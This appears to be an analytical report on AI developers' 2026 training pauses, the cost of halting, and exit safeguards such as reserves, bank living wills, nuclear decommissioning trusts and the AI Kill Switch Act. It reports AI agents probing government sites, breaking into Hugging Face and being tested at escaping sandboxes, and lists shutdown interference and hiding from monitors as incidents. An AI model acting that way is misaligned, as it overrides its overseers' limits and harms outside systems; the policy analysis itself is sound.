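OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a configuration error gave one of its research models limited internet access. The stop became public on 25 September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed several older incidents involving federal websites. Condon describes the decision to stop as being as recent as the announcement, which would make the pause about six days long instead of 11. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

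This stop was broader than the first. It covered OpenAI's most capable models, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* indicates that it included their use by the company's staff. Customers noticed little, and OpenAI held its annual developer conference on 29 September, two days before training resumed.

To test its repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting on 1 October. OpenAI also barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. Outsiders have confirmed little of this. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, said in October that their review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses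 in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired those that affected its main safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. In that time, a competitor or government relying on OpenAI's announcement would have been wrong about whether the company was training. Nobody had promised them prompt notice, and the delay did no known harm. But if two developers had agreed to pause and wait for each other, the same delay could have ended their agreement.

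### How hard a test the stops were

None of these stops lasted long enough to seriously test the obstacles described in earlier sections. The companies kept selling, so they could keep paying their suppliers. They could use at least some of their chips for customers and for work that remained safe. Employees expected to return to the same program within weeks, and there was no reason for the value of their shares to collapse. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figures.

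The safeguards may slow developers more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A developer with a fixed supply of chips would have five-sixths of them left for the work itself, which is equivalent to losing almost nine weeks of computing a year. The loss applies only to monitored work and may shrink as the methods improve. Still, a company that keeps diverting this much computing power to safety gives up more than one that stops for 11 days and changes nothing.

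Competition was also milder than it would be in a long pause by one company. OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted some training in August, so neither was falling behind the other as fast as it might have feared. The overlap was apparently a coincidence, since Anthropic did not disclose its pause until September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls Anthropic the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause, so Google had not announced one by then.

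Investors could not react publicly because neither company's shares were trading. In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, Heath (2026) found it hard to imagine a listed company taking the steps OpenAI took in August without a strong market reaction. Anthropic has been listed since November, so its next pause would be the first test of this view.

The voluntary stops are good evidence that managers at both companies can halt valuable work at short notice and that their staff will accept it. They are weaker evidence that an if-then commitment would make the companies stop, because accidents prompted all three, whereas the written promises mostly concern what a model might be able to do before it has harmed anyone. An accident shows that a danger is real and what engineers need to repair. A worrying test result does neither, so a developer that stopped because of one might not know what would allow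 it to start again.

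## What an AI developer would need to keep an exit credible

The pauses of 2026 lasted only days or weeks, so they didn't test whether OpenAI or Anthropic could afford a longer one. Anthropic may soon have more reason to consider one. According to Rijo, the company added a warning to its share-sale filing in November that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

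### Three exits

The easiest exit is to stop training more capable models and keep selling the current ones. The developer still earns income for a while, and the staff who serve customers keep their jobs, but it loses its future products and has to find a use for the computing power it had reserved for research.

A developer that stops selling general-purpose AI loses nearly all its income at once, unless it has another business. Google would still earn money from advertising, but Anthropic would have to live on its savings while it turned to other work, such as safety research or narrow scientific tools. It would also have to move thousands of business customers to other suppliers.

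Closing the company is harder still. Under Delaware law, the board normally proposes a dissolution and the stockholders vote on it. The company must then pay its debts, or set money aside for them, before stockholders receive anything. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general votes, so they could presumably pass or block a proposal alone. Closure costs little more than ending sales because the largest bills are the same. However, it leaves nobody to guard the models or keep the company's promises.

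### How long Anthropic could pay its bills

Anthropic's published figures suggest that it has roughly $250 billion in cash and short-term investments, before fees and anything it has spent since September. On 30 September, it had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the Chinese financial site East Money (*Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正*, 2026). In November, it received about $91.6 billion from its public share sale. It received another $26.0 billion from seven business partners that bought non-voting shares, including Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Nvidia.

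The payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the simplest costs to estimate. Spread evenly over their terms, the minimum payments in the November filing come to about $34 billion a year. The smaller minimums in the September draft, which KSL described, come to about $31 billion. Broadcom's chip leases add about $32 billion a year if they last five years, as Global Data Center Hub's comparison with the power agreements implies. If staff and other overheads cost another $4 billion, the total using the November minimums is about $70 billion a year, close to the $68 billion Anthropic would earn if it repeated its third quarter four times.

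Actual payments will be uneven. On the schedule EconoTimes reported, they rise from about $71 billion in the first 12 months to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, if the total to 2030 includes the first year. Averaging the whole $900.9 billion until 2045, at about $47 billion a year, would badly understate the bills in the years when a developer that had stopped would be weakest.

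The table shows how long $250 billion would last under four assumptions about revenue. The middle column uses the even payments to the four suppliers, and the last column uses the company's own schedule for all its commitments. Both include the $4 billion of overheads.

| Revenue after the stop | Even payments to four suppliers | Anthropic's own schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at $68 billion a year | Does not run out | About $70 billion left at the end of 2030 |
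| Falls by a fifth every year | Does not run out | 3.7 years |
| Halves every year | 4.5 years | 2.9 years |
| Stops at once | 3.6 years | 2.4 years |

If revenue held steady, Anthropic could stop training and pay its suppliers under either schedule. If revenue halved every year, the company would run out of money under both. If revenue fell by a fifth, whether the company could pay would depend on when payments fell due and how many of them it could cancel. The last column is probably too pessimistic because it includes agreements that Anthropic could leave, and the middle column is probably too optimistic because it omits other suppliers and most power and site agreements.

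Nobody knows which row is closest, because no leading developer has stopped training while continuing to sell. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is only weak evidence, since the company was still training new models.

The resale value of the computing power matters even more than the timing of payments. Anthropic owes the four suppliers about $437 billion under contracts it cannot cancel. If it stopped selling and kept its staff for two years, it would need to recover about 45 percent of that sum, by subletting capacity or negotiating with suppliers, to pay all four in full. It might recover that much if it stopped alone during a chip shortage, but almost certainly not if every developer stopped together.

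The estimate leaves out interest income, which could be $10 billion in the first year at 4 percent. It also leaves out taxes, existing debts and the cost of supporting customers. The company has $14.8 billion of unused credit, but a bank might refuse to lend to a borrower that had just abandoned its main business. Promised investment could disappear too, since Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the stated total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments.

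### Eight requirements

A developer would need more than money. The table lists eight requirements, the evidence that would persuade an outsider that each has been met, and the developer that comes closest to meeting it.

| Requirement | Evidence | Closest example in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash reserves | A published minimum that managers cannot spend on training | Anthropic has the cash but no such minimum; Google has income from other businesses |
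| Computing power that the developer can cancel, transfer or resell | Contract clauses that outsiders can read, and completed sublets | Anthropic's xAI agreement; Meta's four-year leases, with a guarantee attached |
| Staff pay that does not depend on the next release | The share of pay in cash, and regular sales of employees' shares | Google, whose shares depend on many products |
| A body that can order a stop without the consent of those who would lose by it | A written power, and members with no stake in the company | OpenAI's safety committee, which can block a release |
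| Continued service or help with moving for customers | Notice periods in contracts, and a tested replacement | Anthropic, which kept older models on sale in June 2026 |
| Secure custody of model weights | A named custodian with its own funding | None |
| Rehearsal | Published results of drills, including failures | OpenAI and Anthropic, through their unplanned pauses |
| Outside checking | Reports that the company cannot suppress, covering finances as well as safety | Anthropic and OpenAI, for safety only |

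Anthropic would need a reserve of about $75 billion to last one year without revenue. If shareholders expect to earn 12 percent on their money and the reserve earns 4 percent, holding it costs them about $6 billion a year. Managers could also use the cash to keep the program going, as they did at the small drug companies, so a large bank balance is weak evidence of a credible exit unless a rule limits how they may spend it.

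Flexible computing contracts cost more than long ones, so a developer would probably buy only part of its capacity that way. It could also stagger its contracts so that some expire every year. Negotiating the right to sublet would be cheaper, since a supplier that is still paid in full loses little by allowing it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company has begun buying some chips and installing them in data centres that others operate. It could sell those chips without a supplier's permission, but it would bear the full loss as they fall in value.

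Replacing shares with cash would use part of that reserve, but bonuses are easier to change. A developer could tie them to secure operations, or to how well a team carries out a drill, and promise in advance to pay the bonuses if it cancels a release. The promise would cost nothing extra in years when releases go ahead.

The power to order a stop is easy to create but may do a lot of damage if the people who hold it use it badly. Anthropic's trustees cannot halt training, and the founders and employees who, by Mowshowitz's reading, can overrule them are among those who would lose most from a stop. One remedy would be to let the trustees order a halt of up to 90 days, which would then end unless the full board renewed it. That would limit the damage from a mistaken stop and give the trustees time to investigate.

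How much an exit disrupts customers depends on why the developer is stopping. If the danger lies in future models, the developer can give a year's notice and keep earning from its current ones. If the current model is dangerous, customers need a replacement immediately, either an older model or a rival's. Many Claude customers buy it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which develop competing models, so they could switch without finding a new cloud supplier. They would still have to retest their software, which might take a hospital or bank months.

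Guarding the weights would be cheap by comparison. A team of 200 people at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year. The legal arrangements are harder. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but if the company closed, that promise would end just when the weights most needed protection. A developer could name a custodian in advance, such as a government laboratory, and decide whether the custodian should keep or destroy the weights. The developer would have to do this while it was clearly solvent, because a court can reverse a transfer that an insolvent company makes at its creditors' expense.

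The summer's pauses gave OpenAI and Anthropic some practice at halting training, but they did not test a halt in sales, a claim from a supplier or a transfer of weights. Anthropic's revenue was about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so halting all sales for even one day would be expensive. The company could instead withdraw one model for an hour, with notice, and rehearse the rest on paper with suppliers and lenders present. A drill would be most useful if the people running the program did not choose its date.

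Outside checking has advanced furthest on safety. Anthropic has agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes Sam Altman saying that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could confirm that a pause had begun, but they are less suited to judging whether the company could pay for one. Financial auditors have the skills to judge that, but American auditing rules require them to assess whether a company can continue for another year. A developer could pay an auditor to also assess how its finances would hold up if training or sales ended tomorrow.

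### Bank resolution plans

Large American banks already have to prepare for their own failure. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 requires them to write resolution plans, or living wills, that explain how they could go through bankruptcy quickly without spreading panic. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review the plans. If both find a plan not credible and the bank fails to correct it, they can demand more capital or restrict the bank's growth. After two more years, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

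To prepare for a possible failure, the largest banks have had to estimate how much cash each subsidiary would need, place it where the subsidiary could use it, and issue long-term debt whose holders would absorb losses. Regulators also made them rewrite many financial contracts so that the other side cannot cancel as soon as the bank gets into trouble. An AI developer instead needs contracts that it can leave, but its exit plan also depends on contract clauses.

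In April 2016 the two agencies found the plans of five of the eight largest banks not credible. Four of the five corrected theirs in time, but Wells Fargo did not. That December the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017 after it revised the plan. The reviews had consequences, but none of the eight banks has failed since, so nobody knows whether their plans would work.

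Switzerland came closer to a real test in March 2023, when Credit Suisse collapsed, and the case shows that officials may not use even a sound plan if they have an alternative. Regulators had prepared a plan to restructure the bank and considered it ready. The government instead arranged a state-backed takeover by UBS because it feared that using the plan would cause a wider crisis.

A bank's living will differs from an AI developer's exit plan mainly in its aim, which is to keep a failed bank's essential services running, often by selling them to another company. A developer that stops because its models are dangerous would want those models shut down rather than sold, although it might want to sell its buildings and customer support operation. Banks also use their plans when they have no other choice, whereas the board of a solvent AI developer would have to choose to use its plan, and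 having one doesn't ensure that it would.

### Nuclear decommissioning funds

Nuclear power offers a better model for funding an exit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactor owners to show that they can pay to remove the radioactive parts after a reactor closes. Most owners pay into an outside trust that they do not control. The NRC sets the minimum amount with a formula based on the reactor's type and size, adjusted for the costs of labour, energy and waste burial. Owners report on the fund every two years, and every year once closure is near. The NRC limits how much they can withdraw and for what purpose.

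Nuclear decommissioning funds have paid for real exits. Maine Yankee's owners finished dismantling their reactor in 2005. Vermont Yankee closed in 2014, and its owner, Entergy, planned to leave the reactor standing for decades while the fund grew. In 2019 Entergy instead sold the plant and its trust fund to NorthStar, a demolition company that promised to finish most of the work by 2030. The fund allowed a specialist to take over work that Entergy had planned to postpone.

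The system has weaknesses. Part of the money is in shares, and in 2009, after the stock market fell, the NRC asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up apparent shortfalls. The required minimum also leaves out the cost of storing used fuel. But Britain's experience suggests that an underfunded system is better than no fund. Britain built Sellafield, where the THORP plant stands, without setting aside nearly enough money, and taxpayers now face a bill that the National Audit Office put at £136 billion in 2024.

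Most of an AI developer's exit cost would be payments to suppliers, since it has no reactor to dismantle. It also cannot save slowly over a 40-year operating life, as a reactor operator can, because its commitments can grow by tens of billions of dollars in a month. A charge on each new contract would keep pace better. If Anthropic had paid 2 percent of its non-cancelable commitments into a trust as it signed them, the trust would now hold about $8.7 billion. That would cover only a few weeks of computing bills, but it could pay all the staff for a year and pay for guarding the model weights for decades. It makes sense to protect these two expenses first because creditors have little reason to pay for either.

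### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress has focused on whether developers can switch their systems off. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring such a company to maintain the ability to:

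- stop the system from running;
- end all users' access;
- suspend particular accounts or kinds of use;
- shut the system down entirely.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes interference with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and a system pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. The homeland security secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.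 The company would have to preserve the weights, notify users and accept an inspection. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, while the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, one form of such testing, as work in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill might still not apply, because the model was unreleased. The bill also provides no power to halt training, and the secretary could act only after an incident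 had occurred, not in response to a worrying test result.

The fines may also be too small to ensure compliance. The maximum is $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would lose about $180 million a day by obeying an order to stop all sales, nine times the larger fine. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more than the fine.

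In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it. Giella reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, although Trump had threatened to veto their bills. In September the Senate blocked a similar bill by John Kennedy, a Republican. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argues that Congress should require monitoring instead, since AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down.

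Even if the bill became law and worked perfectly, it would ensure only a technical shutdown. A developer could switch off every model within minutes and still owe its suppliers the full minimum payments the next day. The three large cloud contracts alone would cost Anthropic about $94 million a day. The bill does not require developers to hold reserves, keep contracts flexible or plan for staff. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar gap for customers, who could lose a service their businesses depend on. A government order might still make the exit financially easier by triggering change-of-law clauses, if the contracts have them.

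### Objections

Investors may refuse to pay for flexibility. Suppose a five-year computing contract costs 10 a year, and a version that the developer can cancel costs 12. If the developer stops after two years, the cancelable contract saves it 26, but if it never stops, it pays 10 extra. The cancelable contract is worth buying only if the chance of stopping after two years exceeds about 28 percent. If the developer could sublet the fixed contract for 60 percent of its cost, that chance would have to exceed about 56 percent. Few boards would tell shareholders that the developer was that likely to stop.

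This is a good argument for negotiating the right to sublet rather than making every contract cancelable. It also explains why private investors will buy less flexibility than society would want, since they don't count harm to outsiders. Some of Anthropic's newest shareholders have another reason to oppose flexibility, because they also sell the company chips and computing power. Meta's Hyperion leases show that investors will finance an early exit if someone else guarantees their money.

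A developer might also make preparations that are only for show. Banks wrote thousands of pages of plans before regulators found that some of the plans would not work, and Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its finances for a pause included no sum that anyone could check. Outsiders can best protect themselves by giving the most weight to preparations that are hard to fake, such as money in an outside trust or a signed right to sublet. A written plan deserves less weight until outsiders have watched the developer test it.

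A more serious objection is that an exit may leave the field to less careful rivals. But being able to stop does not oblige a developer to stop alone. It also makes the developer a more useful partner in an agreement, since rivals have little reason to pause alongside a company that would go bankrupt if it kept its promise to stop. The objection applies most to closing the company and least to temporarily halting training, which preserves the team and the income.

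Society may lose valuable products if stopping becomes too easy. A mistaken exit could delay medical research or remove software that hospitals rely on, and a reserve of $75 billion is money that isn't being used to build anything. Yet better exits could make AI advance faster. A supporter of the kill switch bill, quoted by Rep. Lieu's office, argues that developers able to shut down their agents will "ship faster, deploy into higher-stakes markets". Real options theory predicts the same. Whether society gains depends on who can use the exit. A developer that can easily escape its own losses will take more risks, and outsiders will be safer only if the developer also stops when they would bear the losses.
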